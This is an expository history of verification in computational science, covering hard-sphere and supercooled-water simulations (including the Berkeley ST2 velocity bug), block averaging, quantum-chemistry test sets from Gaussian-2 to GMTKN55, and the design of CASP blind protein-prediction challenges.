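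"Rather independent" is a fair description. Both teams used the same model, started from an ordered arrangement and used a small box in which a sphere that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. Battimelli notes that Alder also spent two months working on the IBM 704 at Los Alamos. A mistake in any of the shared assumptions could have misled both teams. Alder and Wainwright tested one of them, the size of the box, by comparing 32 spheres with 108, and got the same pressures in each state. The methods differed in how they generated arrangements, which was the part people had doubted. One makes random moves and the other follows Newton's laws, so that part was unlikely to fail in the same way in both.

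Larger runs followed. Alder recalled in a 1997 interview that "machine time was THE important thing", and that the team had set up its programs to run whenever a computer would otherwise have been idle. George Michael, who conducted the interview and published it as *An Interview with Bernie Alder*, ran hundreds of hours of Alder's calculations during the 1958 nuclear tests in the Pacific. A small box could not hold crystal and fluid side by side, so the jumps alone did not give the exact freezing point. In 1968 William Hoover and Francis Ree worked it out by treating the fluid and the crystal separately and finding where the two could coexist. In modern figures, the fluid starts to freeze when the spheres fill about 49.2 percent of the space, and the crystal starts to melt when they fill less than about 54.3 percent.

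The explanation is entropy, which measures how many arrangements are available. In a crowded fluid, many spheres are jammed against their neighbours, while in a crystal at the same density each has some room to move. Above a certain density, the orderly crystal therefore allows more arrangements than the disorderly fluid.

Experimental confirmation came only in 1986, when Peter Pusey and Bill van Megen suspended tiny plastic spheres in a liquid. *Colloidal Hard Spheres* (Royall, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) reproduces photographs of the samples. Over four days, the less crowded samples stayed fluid, while iridescent crystals formed beneath the remaining fluid in somewhat denser ones. This showed that real particles with almost no attraction to each other do freeze. The experiment was weaker evidence for the exact percentages, because Pusey and van Megen set their density scale using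 the freezing behaviour itself.

### From billiard balls to argon

Hard spheres are an idealisation, and according to Chandler, Alder thought it would be impractical to simulate a real liquid. In 1964 Aneesur Rahman of Argonne National Laboratory simulated liquid argon, using 864 atoms that repelled one another strongly at short distances and attracted one another weakly further apart. The average spacing of the simulated atoms matched X-ray scattering data well, but they diffused about 15 percent more slowly than real ones. Rahman also found that an atom tends to bounce back off its neighbours, so its velocity soon reverses on average, whereas the standard theory had predicted that the velocity would fade without reversing.

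Loup Verlet soon extended the work with a faster program and compared the results with X-ray and neutron scattering data. The agreement was good, but hard spheres with a suitably chosen diameter gave almost the same pattern, because the spacing of atoms in a dense liquid depends mostly on the fact that they cannot overlap. The match was therefore good evidence that the simulation packed the atoms correctly, but it did little to test whether the attraction between them was right.

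### How many frames count

A simulated average also needs an error bar, and the obvious calculation, which treats the saved snapshots as independent, can be badly wrong. Suppose a program saves 10,000 snapshots, and the quantity being averaged has a standard deviation of 1. If the snapshots were independent, the uncertainty in the average would be 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

Successive frames are not independent, because the molecules have barely moved between them. Suppose the correlation time is 50 frames, meaning that the resemblance between frames falls by a factor of about 2.7 every 50 frames. Each frame then largely repeats the information in roughly 50 frames before it and 50 after it, so the run yields only one independent sample per 100 frames. The 10,000 frames therefore contain about 100 independent samples, and the real uncertainty is 1/√100, or 0.1, ten times the naive figure.

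In practice nobody knows the correlation time in advance. Block averaging, which Henrik Flyvbjerg and Henrik Petersen analysed in 1989, gets round this. The researcher divides the run into blocks of consecutive frames, averages each block, and calculates the error as if the block averages were independent. Then the researcher repeats this with longer blocks. The estimate rises until the blocks are much longer than the correlation time, and then it levels off. For the run above, the expected results are:

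| Frames per block | Number of blocks | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.097 |

The last figure is nearly right, although with only ten blocks it is uncertain by about a quarter. If the estimate is still rising when too few blocks remain to continue, the simulation was too short.

Block averaging cannot detect a state that the simulation never reached. A run of 32 hard spheres that stayed in the crystal throughout would give a steady pressure and a small, level error bar, even though a second state existed. Repeating the run from a different starting arrangement, or with a different method, is more likely to reveal that state.

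### One liquid or two

The longest dispute of this kind was about water. Very pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, but below about −40 °C it freezes almost instantly. In 1976 Austen Angell and Robin Speedy found that cold liquid water becomes much easier to compress as it gets colder, as if it were approaching a dramatic change. In the early 1990s Gene Stanley's group in Boston proposed that very cold water has two liquid forms, one denser than the other. The change between them would occur under conditions where real water freezes too fast to measure, so theorists turned to simulation.

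Researchers looked for the two liquids by calculating the free energy at each density, F = −kT ln P, where P is the probability that the simulated water has that density. Likely densities show up as basins in a graph of F, so two liquids would give two basins. Physics Today's *The war over supercooled water* (2018) reports that Pablo Debenedetti's group at Princeton found two basins in 2009, but David Chandler and a graduate student, David Limmer, at Berkeley, found only one in 2011. Both groups had used the same model of the water molecule, ST2, so their results should have been identical. Debenedetti told Physics World that "we clearly see two, not one, liquid phases".

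Chandler was one of the most respected theorists of liquids, and Angell recalled that people tended to side with him because of his record. The Berkeley argument was also serious, because ice has almost the same density as the supposed lighter liquid and the 2009 calculation tracked only density. Limmer and Chandler also tracked how crystalline the water was. They concluded that the Princeton runs were too short and that the second liquid was ice that had not finished forming. Short runs had already hidden the freezing of hard spheres in 1954.

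At first the groups cooperated. They agreed to swap fixed arrangements of molecules and calculate the energies, to check that they were using the same model. This is a sensible test, but it can't reveal a fault in how a program moves from one arrangement to the next. Relations soured in 2012, when the Princeton group published new results before the two sides had agreed on an explanation.

Debenedetti hired Jeremy Palmer, who made the Princeton programs three or four times faster, and the longer runs still showed no ice in the second liquid. After Palmer presented the results at a conference in Bristol in 2013, Chandler demanded to know what was wrong with the Berkeley simulations, and Palmer suggested a bug. In 2014 the Princeton group published results from six different sampling methods, some with runs thousands of times as long as the lighter liquid takes to lose all trace of an earlier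 arrangement. All six methods produced two liquids. The group also traced the path from the liquid to ice and back, and got the same free energies in both directions, which should not happen if the second liquid is half-formed ice. Other groups found two liquids as well. By then the evidence strongly favoured Princeton, but nobody could explain the Berkeley result.

### The swapped velocities

The Princeton group asked for the Berkeley code in late 2013 and did not get it. A year later the group announced that it would publish its own code, hoping Berkeley would do the same. In early 2016 Chandler wrote in *Nature* that the Berkeley scripts were "freely available upon request". Palmer and Debenedetti requested them at once and received a working version after several emails and an appeal to the journal's editors. Palmer took about a week to identify three or four possible locations for a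 bug, and the team found the error after a few months of tests.

The Berkeley program used hybrid Monte Carlo, in which each trial move gives the molecules random velocities, runs a short burst of molecular dynamics, and then accepts or rejects the new arrangement according to the change in total energy. The usual acceptance rule gives correct averages only if the starting velocities follow the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the natural spread of velocities at the chosen temperature. The Berkeley program instead picked pairs of molecules and swapped the velocities of their atoms. But an ST2 molecule is rigid, so its atoms cannot move independently, and velocities that suit one molecule do not suit another that points in a different direction.

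When the Princeton team set the temperature to 300 kelvin, the Berkeley program started the molecules with a temperature of about 597 kelvin for their movement through space and about 3 kelvin for their rotation. A rigid molecule has as many independent ways to rotate as to move through space, so the two averaged to the correct 300, and checking only the total kinetic energy at the start would not have revealed the error.

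The water therefore behaved as though it were tens of degrees hotter than intended, too hot for two separate liquids to exist. The original program reproduced Berkeley's published result of one liquid. When the Princeton team changed only how the program chose the starting velocities, two liquids appeared. This is much stronger evidence than another simulation with two liquids would have been, because it also explains how Berkeley got the wrong answer.

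Palmer, Haji-Akbari and colleagues published the analysis in April 2018 as *Comment on "The putative liquid-liquid transition is a liquid-solid transition"*. Chandler had died a year earlier. Limmer still defends the work and argues that a program can, in principle, choose starting velocities in different ways. That is true, but a program that departs from the standard way needs a different acceptance rule, and the Berkeley program kept the standard one. Limmer wrote a reply for the journal, but it did not pass peer review.

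### Why the error could be found

No experiment could have exposed the mistake, because ST2 is only an imitation of water and a real measurement would not show what ST2 itself does. If the Princeton group had used a different model, each side could have blamed the discrepancy on the models. Because both used ST2, at least one of them had to be wrong. (Physicists who calculate the properties of solids have since compared many programs on identical problems in a similar way.)

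Statistical mechanics provided another test. In any liquid at equilibrium, for example, the molecules' movement from place to place and their rotation must have the same temperature. *The Putative Liquid-Liquid Transition Is a Liquid-Liquid Transition* (2018), a conference talk on the analysis, describes the errors as "easily detected" by three consistency checks of this kind. The Berkeley program also gave the wrong energy for ST2 at ordinary pressure, where other programs agreed. Comparing the programs at that pressure in 2011 might have prevented years of argument about conditions that are difficult to simulate with any program.

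Finding the faulty step still required the code. Palmer told Physics Today that nobody could have reproduced the Berkeley algorithm from the published papers. The Berkeley team had used LAMMPS, a standard simulation package, but its open documentation was little help because the fault was in the team's own way of starting each burst of motion.

Limmer said he had always been willing to share the code but lacked the time and staff to make it usable by outsiders, whereas Debenedetti could bring in people to tidy, document and test the Princeton version. Alexandre Hocquet and Frédéric Wieber, who study the history and philosophy of chemical software, argue in *Epistemic issues in computational reproducibility* (2021) that debates about reproducibility tend to overlook the work of maintaining, distributing, licensing and supporting software. Sharing code therefore takes effort, but seven years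 of dispute took a good deal more. The Princeton team found the error within months of getting the program.

The whole argument was about verification rather than real water. Debenedetti answered "No" when *Physics Today* asked in 2018 whether the outcome brought anyone closer to knowing if real water has two liquid forms. The American Physical Society's magazine *Physics* later described simulations by Thomas Gartner and colleagues at Princeton as the strongest computational support so far for two liquids. Their model used a neural network trained on density functional calculations to calculate forces, so the result depends on how well the density functional describes water.

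## Test sets and the spread of quantum chemistry, 1970–2017

Comparing programs, as the Princeton group did with ST2 water, can show which program solves a model's equations correctly, but not how accurately the model describes nature. By 1970 quantum chemists had many approximations but no record of how often or how badly each one failed. John Pople, a British theoretical chemist working in Pittsburgh, did more than anyone to build such a record.

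### One recipe for every molecule

In 1970 Pople's group released Gaussian 70, a program that other chemists could run themselves. Pople proposed what he called a model chemistry, in which a chemist fixes every detail of a procedure in advance, including the basis set, the treatment of electron correlation and the way of finding the molecule's shape, and then applies the same procedure to every molecule.

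A chemist who picks a new basis set for each molecule can keep trying until the answer matches the experiment, perhaps without realizing it, and the match is then little evidence that the method is accurate. With a fixed procedure, the chemist can measure the error on molecules with known energies and expect a similar error on others. This assumes that the new molecules resemble the old ones, and much of the later trouble came from molecules that did not.

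The procedure also had to suit non-specialists. According to the *Award ceremony speech* for Pople's 1998 Nobel Prize, nobody could expect a general chemist to know all the subtle details of quantum chemistry.

Pople's target was chemical accuracy, about 1 kilocalorie per mole. The reason for wanting so small an error is that the quantities chemists care about depend exponentially on energy. For a reaction at equilibrium, the balance between products and starting materials is

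K = e^(−ΔG/RT)

where ΔG is the change in free energy, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 0.593 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 in ΔG changes K by a factor of e^(1/0.593), or about 5.4. If two forms of a molecule are really present in equal amounts, the calculation would give 84 percent of one and 16 percent of the other. Reaction rates depend on the height of the energy barrier in the same way, so a reaction that takes an hour might seem to take 11 minutes, or more than five hours. An error of 5 kilocalories changes the answer by a factor of about 4,600.

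The target is also demanding. Splitting ethane into separate atoms takes about 666 kilocalories per mole, so an error of 1 kilocalorie per mole is about 0.15 percent.

### Gaussian-1 and Gaussian-2

By the late 1980s chemists could treat correlation well enough to reach this target, but only with large basis sets that made the calculation unaffordable for most molecules. Pople and colleagues got round this in 1989 with Gaussian-1, which combines several cheaper calculations. The principle is

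E(good method, large basis) ≈ E(good method, small basis) + [E(cheap method, large basis) − E(cheap method, small basis)]

They assumed that enlarging the basis set changes the energy by nearly the same amount whichever method one uses. *Gaussian-2 theory for molecular energies of first- and second-row compounds* (Curtiss, Raghavachari and colleagues, 1991) presented an improved version and tested one such shortcut on seven reactions. Using the less computationally demanding method for the correction changed the results by at most 0.3 kilocalories per mole.

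Gaussian-2 works as follows:

1. Find the molecule's shape with a cheap treatment of correlation.
2. Calculate the energy at that shape with a better treatment and a medium-sized basis set.
3. Add corrections for a larger basis set and for the correlation still missing.
4. Lower the energy by a fixed amount for each pair of outer electrons, with a tiny further amount for each unpaired one.
5. Add the energy of the molecule's vibrations.

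The fourth step is a correction, not derived from quantum mechanics, for whatever the other steps leave out. It assumes that the shortfall is the same for every electron pair. In Gaussian-1 the team had set this correction to give the right answer for hydrogen. For Gaussian-2 they reset it to about 3.1 kilocalories per mole per pair, so that the errors for 55 other molecules averaged to zero. As a result, the total energies that Curtiss and colleagues list give H₂ a dissociation energy of 104.4 kilocalories per mole, about 1.1 more than the true value.

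The test set contained 125 energies, all of which the team had already used to test Gaussian-1.

| Quantity | Number of cases | Mean absolute error of Gaussian-2 (kilocalories per mole) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to split a molecule into atoms | 55 | 1.16 |
| Energy to remove an electron | 38 | 1.24 |
| Energy released on gaining an electron | 25 | 1.29 |
| Energy released on gaining a proton | 7 | 1.04 |
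| All | 125 | 1.21 |

Gaussian-1 had an average error of 1.53 on the same energies. The team included only experimental values that they considered well established. For the later, larger sets, Curtiss, Redfern and Raghavachari (2007) write in *Gaussian-4 theory* that a value needed a listed accuracy of 1 kilocalorie per mole or better in critical compilations. The rule is sensible, but it favours molecules that are easy to measure. None of the 55 molecules in the first row of the table has more than eight atoms.

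Curtiss and colleagues also applied Gaussian-2 to molecules with doubtful experimental values. For sodium fluoride, one standard compilation gave a bond energy of 113.2 ± 0.5 kilocalories per mole and another gave 122.9. Gaussian-1 had not settled the question because its value, 119.5, fell between the two. Gaussian-2 gave 114.6 and an independent calculation gave 115.1, so the lower figure was probably right. For the carbon molecule C₂, however, Gaussian-2 came out several kilocalories above the measurements, and the team suspected that their own correction for electron pairs was at fault. A good record on a test set gave them grounds to question an experiment, but they still had to consider whether their method could handle the molecule.

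### How density functionals won over the chemists

Density functional theory had existed since the 1960s, and physicists used it widely for solids, but most quantum chemists ignored it. A history published by the research network Psi-k counts only 77 publications on it in 1985. Chemists avoided it partly because some enthusiasts had oversold an older, related method called Xα in the 1970s. The larger problem was its poor accuracy. The simplest functional, the local density approximation, treats each point in a molecule as if it lay in a uniform gas of electrons with the density found at that point. Its average error was 36.2 kilocalories per mole for the energy needed to split each of Pople's 55 molecules into atoms.

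In 1988 Axel Becke, a Canadian theoretical chemist, published a correction that also accounts for how quickly the density changes from place to place. He chose its one fitted number to match the energies of atoms. At a congress in Menton, France, in 1991, he presented results for Pople's own test set, on which the average error had fallen to 3.7.

Pople was disturbed to hear that a method needing so little computation performed nearly as well as Gaussian-2. Peter Gill, then a young researcher in Pople's group, recalls in Nordholm, Baerends and colleagues (2026), *The rocky path of DFT into chemistry*, that Pople "suspected that skullduggery was involved". He and Pople tried to reproduce the results with a modified version of the Gaussian program and, to their surprise, succeeded. They promptly began adding density functionals to Gaussian, and the new version, Gaussian 92/DFT, made the functionals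 available to the program's users.

This was good evidence as well as persuasive, because Becke had neither chosen the molecules nor fitted the functional to them, and a sceptical group repeated the work with its own software. Andreas Savin, another contributor to the same collection, points out that quantum chemists had no useful bounds for judging how good a result was, so they had to rely on statistics.

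The evidence did not explain why Becke's approximation worked. Evert Jan Baerends later compared it with nearly exact values for four small molecules. In each case, the part of the bond energy that the approximation is supposed to describe was wrong by between 5 and 9 kilocalories per mole. Errors in the other parts of the energy must largely cancel this one, and Baerends writes "We do not know" about why they do. He had raised such worries with Becke, who considered them old-fashioned and thought it mattered far more that a method worked than why it did.

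Pople was at first enthusiastic about density functionals, but by the mid-1990s he was calling himself a sceptic. According to Gill, he doubted that anyone could extract the finer effects of correlation from the density alone, and he expected new functionals to depend more and more on fitted numbers.

By then many other chemists had taken up the method, mainly because it let them study molecules that had been too large to calculate. For many density functional theory (DFT) calculations, doubling the size of a molecule multiplies the computation by about 8, compared with 128 for CCSD(T). A colleague told Savin around 1993 that the theory had changed his life for this reason. Experimental chemists began to run calculations alongside their measurements. In a separate essay, Savin quotes an experimentalist on a French national research committee: "Since we have DFT, theory competes with experiment."

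Much of this work used the B3LYP functional. In 1993 Becke found that mixing in about a fifth of the exchange energy from Hartree–Fock improved the results. He set the proportions of the mixture with three numbers, fitted mostly to energies from Pople's test set. The test set had helped density functionals gain acceptance, and now chemists were also using it to make them. Other chemists then replaced one component of Becke's functional with a formula by Chengteh Lee, Weitao Yang and Robert Parr, but kept his three numbers. *Fifty years of density-functional theory in chemical physics* (Becke, 2014) lists more than 43,000 citations for the paper by Lee, Yang and Parr.

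### What an average can hide

Gaussian-2's average error was 1.21 kilocalories per mole, close to chemical accuracy, but its error for sulphur dioxide was 5.1, and Curtiss and colleagues could not explain why.

Methylene shows why a chemist can't use a table of average errors to find the error in the difference between two energies. Gaussian-2 makes the energy needed to split the triplet into atoms 1.0 kilocalories per mole too small, and the energy for the singlet 1.4 too large. Both errors are small, but they have opposite signs, so the gap between the two states comes out at 6.6 instead of 9.0. That is about as far off as the early calculations, which gave 11.5.

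*Assessment of Gaussian-2 and density functional theories for the computation of enthalpies* (1997) expanded the test set from 55 molecules to 148. Gaussian-2's average error on the full set was 1.58, and its largest was 8.2. If its average error on the original molecules was about the same as before, its average on the new ones was roughly 1.8. The largest errors were for molecules with several halogen atoms. The original set had only three molecules with more than one halogen atom, all diatomic. B3LYP had the lowest average error of the seven density functional methods tested, 3.11, but it was off by 20.1 for one molecule.

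The test molecules were still small, which hid a worse problem: B3LYP was less accurate for larger ones. In 2000 Pople's collaborators added 75 molecules, most of them larger. B3LYP's average error was about 8 kilocalories per mole for these, compared with about 3 for the 148 older ones. In 2006 the German theoretical chemist Stefan Grimme compared two forms of octane, a component of petrol, one a straight chain and the other compact and highly branched. Experiments show that the branched form is about 2 kilocalories per mole more stable, but B3LYP predicted that it would be about 8 less stable. Octane has no unusual bonds or elements, so organic chemists would have expected the calculation to be reliable.

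B3LYP and its rivals lacked dispersion, the weak attraction between electron clouds that do not overlap. Chemists had known this for years from calculations on pairs of noble-gas atoms. But *Benchmarking Quantum Chemical Methods* (Mata and Suhm, 2017) recounts that many of them saw it as a minor inconvenience, and that it was unclear whether the small errors would cancel or add up in a large molecule. It took a series of studies on increasingly large molecules, backed by experiments, to convince them that the errors added up. A compact molecule has more atoms close together than a chain does, so leaving out the attraction understates its stability more.

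Erin Johnson, a Canadian chemist, had run into the same problem as a student in 1999. Hybrid functionals gave most organic bond energies well, but they underestimated the stability of crowded molecules. They also overestimated the stability of certain radicals (molecules with an unpaired electron), because approximate functionals tend to spread electrons out too far. Johnson and Becke later developed a correction for the missing dispersion, and Grimme's group developed another. In its simplest form, the correction adds an attraction of −C₆/R⁶ for each pair of atoms, where R is the distance between them and C₆ depends on the elements, and fades it out at short range. Nearly all density functional calculations on molecules now include such a correction, but the spreading of electrons has proved much harder to fix.

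### Fitting to the answers

A test set measures a method fairly only if nobody has used the answers to build the method. Gaussian-2 broke this rule slightly, since one of its numbers was adjusted to fit 55 molecules. Gaussian-4, from 2007, has six adjustable numbers. Its developers chose five of them to minimize the average error over a test set of 454 energies, and fitted the sixth to 13 energies from the same set. They then reported an average error of 0.83 on that set. Fitting only six numbers to 454 energies cannot make the error look much smaller than it is, so the figure is probably not far wrong, but it was measured on molecules used to fit the method.

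Results from the earlier Gaussian-3 better show what happens with new molecules. Its average error was 1.02 on the test set its developers first used, and rose to 1.07 and then 1.13 as they enlarged the set. The rise looks slight because the old molecules still dominate the average. For molecules without hydrogen, which were the hardest, the error rose from 1.66 to 2.10 and then 2.34.

The danger is greater for density functionals, some of which have around 50 fitted numbers. With enough fitted numbers, a formula can reproduce the quirks of its training data, including the experimental errors, and then do badly on other data. Martin Head-Gordon, a former student of Pople's, recalls in the collection by Nordholm and colleagues that developers often fitted such functionals to limited data and kept none back for testing.

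Head-Gordon and Jeng-Da Chai held back some of their data when they designed a functional in the late 2000s. Head-Gordon and Narbe Mardirossian later held back far more. They fitted candidate functionals to about a fifth of some 5,000 energy differences and chose between the candidates by their results on the rest. They searched about 4 trillion possibilities and arrived at a functional called ωB97M-V. It has roughly a third as many fitted numbers as earlier functionals of its type, and its errors span a range about 2.5 times narrower than B3LYP's.

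Holding back data is a real improvement but doesn't fully solve the problem. When developers choose the winner by its score on the held-back data, that data has also shaped the result, and among trillions of candidates some will score well by luck. Blind challenges are a stricter test because they keep the answers from the developers altogether.

### Fifty-five test sets in one

In 2017 Lars Goerigk, Grimme and colleagues published GMTKN55, a collection of 55 test sets with 1,505 energies in all. It covers reactions of small and large molecules, energy barriers to reactions, attraction between separate molecules, and energy differences between shapes of the same molecule. This range makes it harder to overlook a functional that does well on one kind of problem but fails on another.

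One of the sets consists of artificial 16-atom molecules that a computer assembled more or less at random, an approach Grimme calls "mindless" benchmarking. Most of these molecules look absurd to a chemist. That makes them useful, because test sets chosen by experts tend to contain the kinds of molecule that experts already had in mind when they designed their methods.

Combining so many sets into one score takes some care because their typical energies range from below 1 to hundreds of kilocalories per mole. An error of 1 kilocalorie per mole can be negligible in one set and larger than the energies themselves in another. The team's main score therefore divides each set's mean absolute error by the typical size of its energies, multiplies by a common factor to restore the units, and averages the results, weighting each set by its number of cases. Other weightings are equally defensible and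 can change the ranking of methods with similar scores.

Goerigk and colleagues tested 217 variants of density functionals, with and without corrections for dispersion. The corrections improved calculations of ordinary reaction energies as well as of the attraction between molecules. B3LYP was still the default for many chemists, but the team did not recommend it. They wrote that they hoped to change users' views of the common methods.

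The collection has limits of its own. It leaves out the transition metals, such as iron and palladium, on which many catalysts depend. And most of its reference values come from better calculations, usually some form of coupled cluster theory, so a good score mainly means agreement with a more expensive method. (The reference methods do not always agree with one another, particularly for large molecules.)

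### Better energies, worse densities

All these test sets measure energies. In January 2017 Michael Medvedev, Ivan Bushmarinov and colleagues, including the density functional pioneer John Perdew, published a test of electron densities instead. The exact functional would give both the right energy and the right density. An approximate functional fitted to energies alone may give good energies because its errors cancel, and errors in the density might reveal this.

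"Density functional theory is straying from the path toward the exact functional" (2017) compared electron densities from 128 functionals with accurate coupled cluster densities for 14 atoms and ions with two, four or ten electrons. It also compared how steeply the density changes from point to point. From the 1970s until about 2000, newer functionals gave better densities as well as better energies. After that, the energies kept improving, but the densities got worse on average. The paper attributed this to functionals with many parameters fitted to energies, and concluded that the field was moving away from the exact functional.

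Within months, Kasper Kepp, a Danish chemist, objected to the choice of test cases, pointing out that the conclusion rested on very compact systems with two or four electrons. One of them is neon with eight of its ten electrons removed, which chemists are unlikely to encounter in ordinary laboratory work. The exact functional would be right for stripped neon too, but a functional could do poorly there and still describe the outer electrons of ordinary molecules well, which are the ones that form bonds.

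Kurt Brorsen, Sharon Hammes-Schiffer and colleagues therefore used 90 functionals to study the regions between bonded atoms in a series of two-atom molecules. Their results only partly supported Medvedev's team. Among recent functionals of one common type, those that mix in Hartree–Fock exchange, the quality of the density varied a great deal while the quality of the energy hardly changed. They did not find this pattern in two other types. Eunji Sim, Suhwan Song and Kieron Burke argued in 2018 that any general measure of the error in a density is arbitrary, and that the natural measure is how much the error changes the energy.

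The critics were right that results for 14 atoms and ions are little help in choosing a functional for a reaction energy. But Medvedev and colleagues had made a narrower point that still holds, that a falling average error on energies doesn't establish that a functional is getting closer to the exact one. This matters most for molecules outside the test set. Chemists have reason to expect a functional to work on unfamiliar molecules if its physics is nearly right, but if it works because errors cancel in a way nobody understands, the cancellation may fail for any new molecule.

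### The case for experiments

In a 2017 essay, the Göttingen chemists Ricardo Mata and Martin Suhm worried that quantum chemists were testing their methods mostly against other calculations. They observed that many papers on testing these methods contained no experimental results. In GMTKN30, the predecessor of GMTKN55, 14 of the 30 test sets used estimates from CCSD(T) as their reference values, and only a small share of the data came from experiments.

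Mata and Suhm gave an example of what can go wrong. Two ethanol molecules can pair up in several ways, and spectroscopy had shown that in the most stable pair both molecules twist into a compact shape. A later computational study, which claimed an accuracy of about a quarter of a kilocalorie per mole, ranked a pair of untwisted molecules as the most stable, even though it cited the experiments that contradicted this result. The researchers had made their calculations steadily more elaborate but had overlooked a difference between two kinds of pairing. Mata and Suhm think that a careful look at the measured spectra would have exposed the mistake.

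Mata and Suhm called a single match between calculation and experiment almost worthless. Their example is the length at which a straight alkane chain becomes more stable folded back on itself like a hairpin. An old force field called MM2 predicts this length to within the experimental error because it overestimates both the energy needed to bend the chain and the attraction between the two halves by similar amounts. Coupled cluster calculations also agree with the experiment, for much better reasons, and may well be more accurate than the measurement, which is uncertain by one link of the chain in either direction. Mata and Suhm propose testing methods on a wide range of molecules and against measurements of simple quantities, such as shapes and energies, where errors have less room to cancel.

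Chemists often use calculated references, and for good reasons. Nobody can isolate the fleeting arrangement of atoms at the top of a reaction barrier and measure its shape. Measured energies also include the vibration of the nuclei, which most test calculations leave out. And old measurements can be wrong. Mata and Suhm accept these reasons, but ask experimenters to study cold, isolated molecules in a gas, which are easier to compare with theory, and to formally correct outdated values. They want theorists to report the methods that failed as well as those that succeeded.

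Mata returned to the subject in Bunsen-Magazin's *Theory Meets Experiment* (2025), after six years as speaker of a research training group devoted to such experiments. One project measured how a single methanol molecule binds to furan, a small ring-shaped molecule, and eventually determined the energy differences between the possible arrangements to better than a quarter of a kilocalorie per mole. Another re-examined binding energies that Samuel Leutwyler's group in Bern had measured for dozens of pairs of molecules. Many of these had error bars of about the same size, which made them attractive as reference data, but Leutwyler's group had assigned the wrong structure to some pairs. For naphthol and carbon monoxide, new microwave measurements and calculations showed that the carbon monoxide sits at the edge of the naphthol, held by a hydrogen bond. The measured energy was sound, but anyone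 who had used the old structure to test a method against it would have calculated the energy of the wrong arrangement.

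## Blind prediction challenges, 1994–2018

Researchers who predict protein structures began using blind challenges in the mid-1990s. Until then, they had mostly tested their programs on structures that anyone could look up.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape with X-rays or nuclear magnetic resonance could take years. A program that worked out the shape from the sequence would save much of that work, and in the early 1990s several groups seemed close to having one. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recall that the methods did not perform as well as hoped, and that some of the successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already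 knew the structure. This can happen without cheating, because a developer can unintentionally fit a program to known proteins. According to *CASP and Other Community-Wide Assessments to Advance the Field of Structure Prediction*, a textbook chapter, the demand for a better test came partly from users worried about over-optimistic claims.

In 1994, John Moult of the University of Maryland and three colleagues organised the first Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, which has taken place every two years since. In *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (1995), Moult, Pedersen and colleagues argued that the only objective test was to have people make predictions "without any knowledge of the answers".

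### The rules and what they prevent

The design has changed little, and each rule blocks a particular way of looking better than one is.

1. The organisers ask experimenters for the sequences of proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not released. Nobody can tune a program to an answer that is not yet public.
2. Every target has a deadline, and the organisers log each prediction as it arrives. A team cannot revise its model after seeing the answer, or claim later to have known it all along.
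3. A team may submit only a few models for each protein (five, by the 2000s) and has to say which it thinks is best. Otherwise it could submit hundreds and point to whichever one happened to fit.
4. The assessors see group numbers instead of names until they have presented their results to one another, which keeps reputations out of the ranking.
5. The assessors are independent of the organisers and may not compete in what they judge. Manfred Sippl's group had been among the most successful in the first three rounds, but it could not enter the fourth because it was assessing one of the categories.
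6. The organisers publish all the predictions and scores, and they ask the teams that write up their work to explain what went wrong. A team cannot report its successes and drop the rest.

The rules of these challenges don't require anyone to understand how a method works, so they suit a neural network as well as a physics-based calculation.

Secrecy is the hardest part to maintain. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) describes how the organisers tightened it for the seventh round, in 2006, after several structures had leaked during the sixth. They cut the usual time for predictions to three weeks, and the largest suppliers of targets arranged for the public database of protein structures to hold back their new entries, also for three weeks. Even so, information about four of the 104 targets came out early and the organisers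 had to cancel them. The assessors rejected three more because the experimental structures were not good enough.

The leading groups also have to take part, but in 1994 they had good reasons not to, because entering took a lot of time and put their reputations at risk. Every known group in one category agreed to enter. In the most difficult category, four people whom the organisers regarded as key did not compete. Two declined and two agreed but submitted nothing, and Moult, Pedersen and colleagues left the interpretation to readers.

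### What went wrong in 1994

The organisers collected 33 proteins for CASP1. Experimenters did not solve some of the structures in time and released others too soon, so the predictions covered only 24 proteins. Thirty-five groups submitted about 130 predictions in three categories, which differed in how much known structures could help the predictor.

| Category | What the predictor starts from | Predictions | Outcome |
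|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative modelling | A known structure with a clearly similar sequence | 34 | Right overall shape, many errors in detail |
| Threading | A library of known shapes, none with an obviously similar sequence | 66 | Often the right shape, with the sequence wrongly lined up on it |
| Ab initio | The sequence and general knowledge of how amino acids interact | 29 | Close to random |

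Even the easiest category went badly. The amino acids in natural proteins are left-handed, but the textbook chapter reports that 14 of 43 models contained at least one place where the handedness was wrong. The fault probably crept in when the teams adjusted their models to lower the calculated energy. It is a failure of verification, and a simple check on the model would have caught it without any experiment. (The mirror-image amino acids had gone by the next round.)

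Lupas and colleagues describe a more discouraging result. Predictors can copy the known structure of a related protein, and the teams found it hard to produce a model more accurate than the best available copy. Refining a model with energy calculations tended to make it worse. The best copy gave later rounds a useful baseline, because a roughly correct model may owe all of its accuracy to the structure it started from.

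Moult, Pedersen and colleagues wrote that "plenty went wrong with these predictions" and considered this the main value of the exercise. They also warned against using the results to condemn or praise any group. Some teams had put in much more effort than others, a few had attempted only one protein, and the assessors had worked out some of their criteria as they went along.

### How to score a half-right model

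Researchers usually compared two structures by their root-mean-square deviation, the square root of the average squared distance between each atom's predicted and true positions. One badly predicted region can dominate this measure. Suppose a model of a 100-amino-acid protein places 90 amino acids half an ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) from their true positions, but places the other ten, which form a loose tail, 30 ångströms away. Its deviation is about 9.5 ångströms, the same as for a useless model in which every amino acid is 9.5 ångströms out of place.

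Since CASP3 in 1998, assessors have mainly used the global distance test, GDT_TS. A computer lays the model over the measured structure as well as it can and counts how many amino acids lie close to their true positions, judging each by its central carbon atom. The score is

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström of their true positions, P₂ the percentage within 2, and so on. If a model has 40 percent within 1 ångström, 60 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, it scores (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4, or 70. The model with the loose tail scores 90, and the useless one scores 0.

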